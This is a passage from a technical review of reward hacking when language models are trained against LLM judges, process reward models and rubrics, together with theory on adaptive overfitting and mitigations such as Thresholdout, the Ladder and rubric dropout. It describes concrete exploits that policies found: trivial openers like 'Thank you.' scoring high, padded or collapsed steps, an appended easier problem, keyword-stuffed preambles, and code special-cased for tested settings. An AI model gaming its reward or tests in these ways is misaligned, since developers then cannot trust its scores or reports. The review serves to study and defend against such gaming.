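On any one label, the k/2 remaining guessers cast independent votes. The number of correct votes exceeds half by 0.2k/√n on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.35√k. The lead is therefore 0.56√(k/n) standard deviations. Near its center, the normal curve turns each standard deviation of lead into about 0.4 of extra probability, so when k is well below n the vote is right with probability

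1/2 + 0.225√(k/n)

For n = 10,000, the standard deviation of a single guesser's accuracy is half a percentage point. With 500 guessers, about 250 pass the filter, with an average accuracy of 50.4%. On each label, an average of 126 of them vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the majority is right 55% of the time.

| Guessers (k) | Best single guesser | Vote of those above 50% | Either one on new labels |
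|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52.2% | 50% |
| 500 | 51.5% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71.4% | 50% |

Picking the best single guesser gives the contestant only a small advantage, which grows with √(log k), as in the square-root law for KL divergence. The vote gives a much larger advantage because it combines information about the labels from all k scores. It needs only one round of adaptivity, since the contestant can choose all the random guesses before seeing any score.

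### A limit measured in bits

The contestant needs to know only whether each guesser scored above 50%, which is one bit per query. A second paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), uses a simple argument to bound the damage any strategy can do with a given number of bits.

If the replies add up to k bits, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of replies. For a fixed strategy, that means at most 2^k possible final classifiers. The chance that any particular one of them has a score on n labels more than τ away from its true accuracy is at most 2e^(−2τ²n). Adding up these chances over all 2^k classifiers shows that, except with probability β, the final score is off by no more than

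τ = √( (k log 2 + log(2/β)) / (2n) )

For 500 one-bit replies, 10,000 labels and β = 0.01, the limit is 13.3 percentage points. The random guessers gain 5 points, which is well below the limit, but their gain grows at the same rate. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves matching upper and lower limits of order √(k/n) for a loop in which a language model proposes programs and the scorer reports only whether each one beats the current best. The lower limit assumes that programs can behave differently on different test cases.

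With one-bit replies, the inflation can double when the number of queries quadruples, and quadrupling the number of labels halves it.

### The reusable holdout

The second paper by Dwork and colleagues also describes a way to answer far more queries safely. The analyst can use the training set freely but reaches the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each query, the algorithm

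1. computes the average on both sets;
2. compares the difference with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding random noise to the threshold;
3. returns the training average if the difference is below the threshold;
4. otherwise returns the holdout average plus noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget B.

The algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out. As long as the training and holdout sets agree, the analyst learns only that they agree, since the training average was already available. The noise prevents any single holdout example from noticeably changing the replies, which keeps the analyst from fitting later queries to particular examples.

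With high probability, every reply is within a chosen tolerance of the true average until the budget B runs out. The number of holdout examples this requires grows with the logarithm of the number of queries and roughly with √B. An analyst can therefore ask a number of queries that is exponential in the number of holdout examples, as long as the training set gives misleading answers to only a limited number of those queries.

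Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and strongly enough in each, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63%, but its true accuracy was 50%. The inflation is larger than for 500 random guessers because the analyst queried the holdout set about all 10,000 attributes and used only the strongest. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, and the analyst still found a good classifier when 20 of the attributes did predict the label.

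The proof holds regardless of where the first estimate comes from. A developer could therefore use an LLM judge's average score in place of the training average and a set of trusted labels as the holdout. Agreement between the two would use almost none of the budget, while each clear disagreement would use up part of it. This is practical for mathematics problems, where one answer key can grade any number of policies, but much less so for essays, because someone has to read each new policy's essays to produce trusted labels.

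### What a graded score adds

An exact count of correct answers out of 10,000 could carry more than 13 bits, while a yes or no carries at most one, but not all of those bits are useful. In the guessing example, a contestant who reverses the guesses of everyone who scores below 50%, instead of discarding them, gets 57.1% from 500 one-bit replies. Weighting the votes by exact scores raises this only to 58.8%.

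Graded scores help much more when each query is a small change to the last one, because a yes-or-no verdict usually stays the same and doesn't show whether the change was in the right direction. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), strong attacks on image classifiers need only dozens of queries to find a slightly altered image that the classifier mislabels when it returns confidence scores, but thousands when it returns only the predicted label.

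The factor is probably smaller for a policy in training. An attack on a classifier works on one image at a time, but a policy writes many different answers, and the share that the judge accepts is a graded signal. A developer can estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error) from 100 accept-or-reject verdicts. These verdicts hide the direction of improvement only when the judge accepts nearly all of the policy's answers or nearly none.

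Reporting several criteria separately also reveals more. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied leaderboards where users can weight the criteria as they like. For k submissions, the number of test examples needed grows with log k when there are a few fixed criteria, but with √k once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log k. Almost every submission can then set a record under some weighting, and each record reveals something about the hidden data.

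They also attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They submitted thousands of random combinations of two models and used the feedback to build a final combination. When the leaderboard published the per-criterion scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all criteria, the final combination was a false winner in 95% of trials, ranking first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score, the rate was 48%. These were deliberate attacks, and it is an open question how often ordinary development produces false winners. There was little overfitting in the real competition that Blum and Hardt examined, which had 1,785 valid submissions.

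### Coarse and noisy scores as a defense

If graded scores reveal too much, a developer could round them or add noise, but mild rounding does not stop the guessing strategy. The competition site Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, while the strategy works with any error up to 1/√n, which is one percentage point for n = 10,000 labels.

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the contestant's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old score. Random guesses beat the previous best less often as it rises, so most of them reveal almost nothing. A simulated attack with 4,000 labels badly inflated scores on the ordinary leaderboard but hardly inflated those on the Ladder. However, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder's worst-case guarantee requires about a million labels to keep the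 error to 0.01, and points out that a contestant with unlimited accounts can get around the defense.

A Ladder suits a developer who is choosing between finished models or training checkpoints. It can't supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where the algorithm needs to compare individual answers, most of which set no record. Rounding and noise are possible there, but they also hide information that the policy needs to learn the task:

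- *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared graded and yes-or-no rewards for drawing boxes around objects in images. With a yes-or-no reward, the policy stopped improving once its boxes passed the threshold, and sampling more answers didn't help.
- In an experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), coarse scores did little harm, but noise was costly. The verifier checked ten features of each answer, and the true reward at the end of training was 0.82 when 5% of the checks were random errors, 0.68 at 15% and 0.64 at 30%. At 15%, an optimizer without clipping collapsed to 0.08.

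Adding noise to the scores also does little to stop a policy from exploiting a blind spot, because training averages over many scores. Suppose a judge overrates a certain phrase by 0.2 points out of ten, and the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Over 400 answers with the phrase, the standard deviation of the average noise is 0.1 points, half the size of the bias. A training run of tens of thousands of answers can easily include 400 with a common phrase. In image classification, Dashtbani and colleagues found that randomizing the confidence scores improved robustness by up to 80% against one strong attack. However, that defense works against attackers with small query budgets, and it does nothing when they see only labels.

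*AgentTune* (2026), a system for training language-model agents, instead draws the judge's prompt at random for each call so that a policy can't fit a single prompt. This should reduce errors that depend on the prompt's wording, but not errors that the judge makes under every wording.

### Overfitting to prompts and exploiting the judge

The theory of adaptive queries is about one kind of error. Take a policy that a judge has scored on n prompts. The gap between the reported score and the true quality has two parts:

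reported score − true quality = (judge's average on these prompts − judge's average on all prompts) + (judge's average on all prompts − gold average on all prompts)

The first difference comes from using a finite sample. It can grow with the number of queries, and scoring the finished policy on fresh prompts removes it, apart from chance variation. The second comes from the judge's systematic errors, and no number of fresh prompts changes it. When the judge itself supplies the scores, every limit above, including the guarantee for the reusable holdout, applies only to the first difference.

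Both parts occur in practice. The hash experiment by Yue and Vance was almost pure overfitting to a finite sample, because the policies exploited the grader's errors on training questions but not on new ones. Gallego found a similar pattern when three frontier models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics processors to run faster on fixed test configurations. Of 53 programs that improved on those tests, 16 failed to improve on a configuration held back until the end, though in two of these cases the hardware left no room for a gain. One program had a special code path for the tested setting and ran 8.1 times as fast as the original there, but 10% slower than the original on the held-back one.

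*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a policy that collapsed to short openers such as "Solution", which its judge consistently rewarded. The judge's error didn't depend on particular prompts, so the policy would also have scored high on new prompts with the same judge.

A systematic error also takes very little information to exploit. Singling out one phrase among a million takes about 20 bits. Overfitting alone could use those 20 bits to inflate a score on 10,000 labels by about 3 points at most, but a phrase that the judge always accepts can raise the score to 100%. A policy in training searches much less efficiently, so exposure predicts when exploitation begins better than a count of bits does.

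For an ordinary training run, the bit limit is too loose to help even with overfitting. The runs by Lyu and colleagues used 76,800 one-bit verdicts. Even if the policy learned about its prompts only from those verdicts, keeping the worst-case inflation to 5 points would require more than 10 million prompts.

When a reward model is fitted to human labels, its errors come partly from the finite sample of labels. But the developer used those labels before the policy made its first query, so further queries reveal more about the reward model and nothing new about the labels. The theory therefore sets no limit on how often the policy may query the reward model, although more queries allow more overoptimization. New prompts won't correct the reward model's errors, but refitting it with new labels might.

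### A prompt tuned to its judge's keywords

A system can exploit a judge without changing a model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running automated loops that improved the prompts of agents reviewing contracts, legal compliance and code. In each round, a language model proposed changes to an agent's prompt, and the system tested the new version and decided whether to keep it.

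In the compliance tasks, the agent had to flag faulty clauses and explain what was wrong with them. An LLM judge checked whether each explanation matched a human reviewer's. The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily, and the optimizing model changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of these terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses didn't change.

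This took very few queries by the standards of reinforcement learning. The compliance test sets had fewer than 20 cases each, and a typical run lasted about five rounds. But the optimizing model worked from a diagnosis of failed cases, which can reveal far more than a pass or fail. It could also write the preamble directly into the prompt, whereas a reinforcement learning policy would first have had to produce one by chance.

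The same project had a case that looks like ordinary overfitting. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories until it gave exactly the human score on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the same judge matched only 51.9% of the scores. Part of the drop may come from the reference scores themselves, because a language model supplied them for the other 39 directories.

Wahi's later design sets some cases aside at the start and reports only their overall pass rate after each round. In one run on the largest test set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases, which is some evidence against overfitting. Wahi also expects such a holdout to catch gross cases of keyword tuning, but that seems doubtful if the same judge scores the held-out cases, because the preamble would raise scores there too. A comparison with the agent's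 precision, which the system measured against human decisions about each clause, exposed the keywords.

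## Scoring steps and criteria instead of whole answers

A judge can score every step of a solution, or check an answer against a list of criteria, instead of giving one verdict on the whole. According to the third premise, this extra detail exposes the policy to more of the judge's errors or creates new ones. Policies have learned to exploit step scores within a few dozen training steps. In the clearest cases, though, the fault was in the formula that combined the scores. Changing the formula without changing the number of scores delayed the exploit or replaced it with another.

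### How a scorer can grade part of an answer

A *process reward model* (PRM) reads a solution up to a given step and scores that step. Developers train it on labels for individual steps, which are expensive to collect. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that PRM800K, the most widely used human-labeled dataset, took 800,000 step labels to cover only 12,000 problems.

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as "mentions the risk of dehydration". An LLM judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler form of partial credit, in which an LLM judge looks for five key parts of the correct solution and gives credit for each one it finds.

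Finer scores can show which part of an answer earned the reward. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, rejecting the whole answer makes all ten steps less likely, including the six good ones, while step scores can single out the seventh. Finer scores can also give a signal where full success is rare. If a policy solves a problem once in 100 tries, about 90% of groups of ten answers contain no correct one, and with a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO gets no training signal from those groups.

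*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested both benefits on mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 64 attempts. A copy of the same model acted as the judge. It compared each attempt with a human-written solution that the policy never saw, and marked the attempt's progress from 1 to 5. In one version the judge marked only the finished attempt. In the other it marked the attempt after every section, and each section's reward was the change in the mark. All the policies then trained for another 500 steps with a right-or-wrong reward. The table shows the percentage of problems they solved on a single try in four sets of competition problems.

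| Reward in the first stage | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 56.0 | 58.8 | 42.9 | 35.3 |
| Graded mark for the whole attempt | 59.1 | 61.7 | 49.1 | 37.9 |
| Graded mark for each section | 58.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 35.7 |

Graded marks beat the right-or-wrong reward on all four sets, whether they were given to each section or to the whole attempt. Marking each section beat marking the whole attempt on only one set. Most of the benefit therefore came from distinguishing better wrong answers from worse ones, and identifying which parts of an answer earned the credit added little.

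The judge also depended on the human-written solutions. On a fixed set of mathematics attempts, its error rate (the average of its false-positive and false-negative rates) was 17.8% when it had a correct solution to compare against and 39.2% when it had none. On coding problems, where a program can run the tests, a larger policy solved 55.0% on the first try with the right-or-wrong reward and 41.9% with graded marks.

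### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Agents exploited rewards for partial progress long before language models. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 agent that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It received a bonus for moving toward the goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such extra rewards, known as *shaping*, are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state looks. For a language model, a state is the answer so far. When a step leads from state s to state s′, add the extra reward

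F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, and that no other form of shaping reward guarantees this in every environment.

The proof is easy to see when γ = 1. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the extra rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the finished answer has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(start), which is the same for every answer to the prompt.

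For example, suppose a judge estimates the chance that an unfinished solution will lead to the right answer. It gives 0.2 before any steps, 0.5 after a useful first step and 0.8 after a useful second step. The final step states the answer, which earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A second solution, for comparison, takes the first useful step, repeats it four times in other words and then guesses wrong.

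| Solution | Judge's estimates after each step | Final reward | Final reward plus the estimates | Final reward plus the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5, 0.8 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Wrong and padded | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −0.2 |

In the last column, the changes are +0.3, +0.3 and −0.8 for the right solution, and +0.3, four zeros and −0.5 for the padded one. Both sets add up to −0.2, so the right solution still leads by exactly one point. If the developer adds the estimates instead of the changes, every extra step earns another 0.5, and the padded solution scores higher. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that bonuses an agent can collect at every step can favor longer attempts or delay the end of the task.

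The judge's estimates don't have to be accurate, because a wrong potential leaves the ordering of policies unchanged as long as it is zero at the end of every finite episode (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). If the judge gave 0.95 to a worthless step, the policy would gain 0.75 at that step and lose 0.95 later. An unreliable LLM judge is therefore well suited to providing potentials. Most systems don't use a judge's scores as potentials, however, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that with general step rewards, bad scores from a language model can change which policy is best.

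The theorem also applies only to the best possible policy, so it doesn't predict how a policy will behave after 500 steps of training. Shaping doesn't fix errors in the final reward either. If an LLM judge accepts "{" as a correct solution, "{" remains a best answer after shaping. The theorem also doesn't cover the way GRPO rescales rewards within each group. *TACO* (2026), which uses this form of shaping to train models to use tools, therefore presents the theorem as an argument for its design, not a guarantee.

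### Summing the scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B with PPO on competition mathematics. The policy earned a reward for a correct final answer plus the sum of the scores that a process reward model (PRM) gave each step. It was less accurate than a policy trained on the final-answer reward alone. Its solutions grew longer and filled up with short, pointless steps, some of them only a single word or an emoji. The policy collected a total of 146 points on a question about the next terms of a sequence.

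The PRM correctly scored these steps low. It gave the emoji 0.20 and the step "nothing" 0.13, while it gave the real steps at the start more than 0.9. But any score above zero increases the sum, so a long enough string of bad steps will outscore a good solution.

Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two fixes, and both made training stable. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so good steps earn nothing and bad ones lose points. With a threshold of 0.9, the emoji would lose 0.7 points instead of gaining 0.2. *Delta* rewards the difference between adjacent scores, much as a potential does, so the total stays bounded however many steps there are.

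### Taking the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, proposed PURE, a method that scores a solution by its worst step. They trained a process reward model (PRM) on the human labels of PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. PURE multiplies each step's score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), where the weights add up to 1 and a smaller T favors low scores more strongly. They trained with T = 0.1, which gives a step that scores 0.2 about 1,100 times the weight of one that scores 0.9. The sum of the weighted scores is therefore close to the lowest step score.

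Cheng and colleagues show the difference on a real nine-step solution. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The PRM gave negative scores to the four wrong steps. Here, a step's advantage is the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, with no baseline subtracted. The minimum uses T = 1.

| Step | PRM score | Advantage with the sum | Advantage with the minimum |
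|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the sum, training on this solution makes planning more likely and solving less likely, although the solution failed. With the minimum, every step becomes less likely, and the probability of the first wrong step falls the most.

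In full training runs, using the sum caused a collapse at step 25. By step 80, the policy's average score on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps, and the best version averaged 49.3. The policy trained with the minimum reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the steps needed by one trained with an answer key. At step 270, though, its share of correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's scores rose.

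Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their policies exploited the PRM:

- **Planning without solving.** This came from the sum, as in the table.
- **Solutions with a single step.** One version subtracted the average step score of the other solutions from every step. Longer solutions lost this amount more often, so the policy learned to write everything as one enormous step.
- **Answers with no steps at all.** The policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. A PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing whether anything follows, so it gave these openings high scores. This was the exploit that appeared at step 270, and it occurred in every run that used the PRM alone.

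Cheng and colleagues addressed the last exploit by giving the policy answer-key rewards on a randomly chosen tenth of the problems. Training then stayed stable, and the best policy averaged 53.3, compared with 48.3 for one trained on the answer key alone. The same tenth of the problems didn't save the version that summed the step scores, which also collapsed at step 25. It didn't fully protect the version that used the minimum score either. In another run with the weight of the step scores doubled, long and repetitive answers began to pass the answer check at step 361, and training collapsed by step 365.

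### Averaging, and what each formula rewards

Averaging step rewards instead of adding them removes the reward for length alone, although a policy can raise an average too. *rePIRL* (2026) uses averaging when it trains its PRM, to limit reward hacking.

Rahman and colleagues trained PRMs without human labels or answer keys. A language model checked every step of a solution 16 times, and the majority verdict became the label. They used the resulting PRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reward formulas. One of them was

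reward = 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (verdict on the whole solution)

The policy responded with *step inflation*, splitting simple operations into many small steps that the PRM marked correct, so the wrong steps became a smaller share of the total. A problem that it solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later on. If a solution has ten steps and two are wrong, splitting the eight correct ones into 28 raises the share of correct steps from 80% to 93% and the reward by 0.05. This small gain matters because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. When all the solutions in a group get the same overall verdict, the policy can learn only from small differences like this one.

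A second formula led to the opposite exploit, *step reduction*. It gave each correct step a reward of 1 divided by the number of steps, then subtracted the average step reward across the group. Suppose that average is 0.08. A solution with ten correct steps gets 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02 per step, or 0.2 in total, while a solution written as a single correct step gets 0.92. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one step. This is essentially the single-step exploit that Cheng and colleagues found, with the same cause.

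The third exploit appeared without step rewards, when Rahman and colleagues rewarded only the PRM's overall verdict and set no format rules. The policy attempted the problem and then appended a different one that it could solve. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave full marks. Training rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to almost zero. The exploit stopped when a rule allowed only one final answer, with no text after it.

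The next table applies three formulas to four made-up answers with step scores between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Wrong solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Wrong solution with 16 trivial steps added | the same, then 0.95 sixteen times | 17.6 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| "Thank you." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

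Summing the step scores rewards padding, taking the minimum rewards very short answers, and averaging rewards both. None of the three ranks the correct solution first, even though the PRM gave low scores to the mistakes in the wrong one. The minimum is still the best choice, because checking the final answer can prevent its only exploit.

Rewarding changes in score, as in ExpRL, avoids most of this. ExpRL's reward for the first section is that section's score minus the final score, so the rewards over a whole attempt always add up to zero. Answers still grew steadily longer until they hit the length limit, which didn't happen when the judge scored only the finished attempt.

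### Rubrics that reward including more

A rubric gives the judge many small questions instead of one large one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample with about 26 criteria per prompt. The policy usually receives only the weighted total, which is finely graded but doesn't indicate which sentence earned it.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers on the same rubrics. The policy never trained on the panel's verdicts. The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check, and measured exploitation as the share of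 these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward climbed steeply while the panel's reward leveled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Part of the rise with GPT-4o-mini may have occurred because the policy had fewer criteria left that it could learn to meet, so random errors by the judge made up more of the new credits. But that wouldn't explain why the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

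The judges' errors fell into three groups. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the judge gave credit when the answer supplied only some of the things a criterion asked for. In 35%, it gave credit for something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. These proportions hardly changed during training or between the two judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the other judge. Unlike the biases in CHERRL, these weaknesses weren't planted. As the policies trained, they made more use of the weaknesses that were there from the start and didn't seem to discover new ones.

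The rubrics were incomplete, so even a perfect judge wouldn't have solved the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model with the medical policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

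About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is correlational, since no run changed the balance of the criteria, and there was only one run per setting. But the rubric's detail probably made matters worse, because the policy could learn exactly which additions would raise its score.

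Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no panel. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked. The training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not indicate when to stop training.

### Changing the criteria at every step

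If a policy exploits a criterion because it can count on the reward, one remedy is to make the reward less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that GRPO could compare them fairly. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the gold reward on two benchmarks the policies hadn't trained on.

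The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The late score is the average gold reward over steps 400 to 600. The last column for each subject gives the percentage of criteria that the training judge credited and the gold judge rejected.

| Criteria removed | Medical: peak | Late | Wrongly credited | Science: peak | Late | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
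| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping criteria barely changed the policies' peak scores, but the scores fell less afterward. Between its peak and step 600, the science policy lost 21.5 points with the full rubric and 16.4 with half the criteria removed. With the full rubric, it also filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists. Policies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters mostly benefited too, although one run showed no gain and the better dropout rate varied. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none.

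Many criteria are near-copies of each other, which weakens the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the gold reward further for every model size in both subjects.

The reason dropout works is less clear. It multiplies the average advantage by a constant, which GRPO's rescaling removes, and adds noise that is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on one criterion. Suppose one answer beats its group on a single criterion worth ten points, while another beats it on ten criteria worth one point each. With half the criteria removed at random, both gain five points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and about 1.6 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as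 an intuition, not an established mechanism. Noise in a judge's scores tends to average out over a long run, so dropout may only slow such shortcuts down.

Dropout also reduces feedback density, because fewer criteria count toward each reward. The gain might come from using fewer criteria, from repeatedly changing them, or from both. A run that used a fixed half of each rubric would help separate these explanations. Concentrating the reward on fewer criteria isn't enough by itself. Another method, POW3R, gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most, but its late medical score was 27.0, lower than with no intervention.

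### Does finer scoring bring exploitation forward?

Direct comparisons of graded and all-or-nothing rewards point in different directions, and most of them measure performance, not exploitation:

- *ACE-SQL* (2026) trained a model to pick the database columns needed for a query. A reward for exactly the right set improved its selections by 2.7 points and a graded reward by 0.8. The graded reward also made the full system 1.5 points worse than before training, possibly because the model learned to make plausible but incomplete selections.
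- *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trained models to put the parts of a long document in order. Partial credit made little difference for a Llama model, but a Qwen model did much worse without it.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared giving credit on a coding task in proportion to the tests passed with giving credit only for passing them all. They found no significant difference in the onset of reward hacking.

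PURE provides the best evidence that the formula for turning step scores into a reward matters more than the number of scores. It tested the sum and the minimum of the step scores, with the same PRM scoring every step of 512 solutions per training step. The policy collapsed after about 13,000 scored solutions with the sum, while exploitation began after about 138,000 with the minimum and took a different form. In the ScalePRM runs, Rahman and colleagues also turned one PRM's verdicts into a reward in different ways, and depending on the method, the policy produced solutions with more and more steps or with only one.

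There is good evidence that finer scores create new scoring errors. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that every additional shaping reward gives the policy something else to exploit. There is much weaker evidence that finer scores help a policy find errors that a single verdict would also have contained, even though a graded reply can carry more information per query.

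Policies can find some of the new exploits very quickly, however. A policy can exploit a judge that accepts "{" only after it writes "{", which an ordinary model almost never does. A sum of step scores is easier to exploit because solutions in the first batch already differ in their number of steps, and each added step brings a little more reward. The policy can therefore move toward the exploit gradually, which probably explains why summed scores ruined a policy in 25 training steps. This suggests checking, before training, whether a reward rises with the number of steps, the length of the answer or the number of claims.

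## Whether a stronger judge slows exploitation

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many cheap verdicts or fewer careful ones. A careful verdict might come from a larger judge, one that reasons before it scores, or one that also reads a critic's objections. Each has reduced exploitation in at least one experiment. But a judge that does better on a fixed test set can still train a worse policy, and a judge that learns from a stronger model can learn to miss the same flaws that model misses.

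### Two accounts of what sets the pace

On the *gap account*, the difference in ability between the judge and the policy determines how soon exploitation begins. A policy more capable than its judge can write errors that the judge can't spot. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On the *judge account*, the judge's own accuracy matters instead, because a judge that makes few errors leaves any policy little to exploit.

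If the gap account is right, developers have to improve the judge every time they improve the policy, whereas under the judge account, a judge that held up against one policy should hold up about as well against a more capable one. Swapping in a better judge can't show which account is right, because it raises the judge's accuracy and changes the gap at the same time. An experimenter needs to compare pairs of judge and policy that have similar gaps but different judges.

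### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) makes such a comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The eight judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, read each problem and solution without a reference answer. The reward rose with the judge's confidence that the final answer was correct.

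Wang measured each judge's accuracy before training by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. To track exploitation, Wang set a threshold at which each judge accepted 80% of right answers, then followed its false-positive rate. If the rate starts at f₀ and later reaches f, the *fooled fraction* is

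(f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

A judge that accepts 27% of wrong answers at first and 86% later has a fooled fraction of about 0.8. In the table, onset is the step where this fraction reaches 0.3, and depth is its average over steps 101 to 150. Each step had 64 scored answers.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Onset (step) | Answers scored by onset | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 49 | 3,200 | 0.37 |
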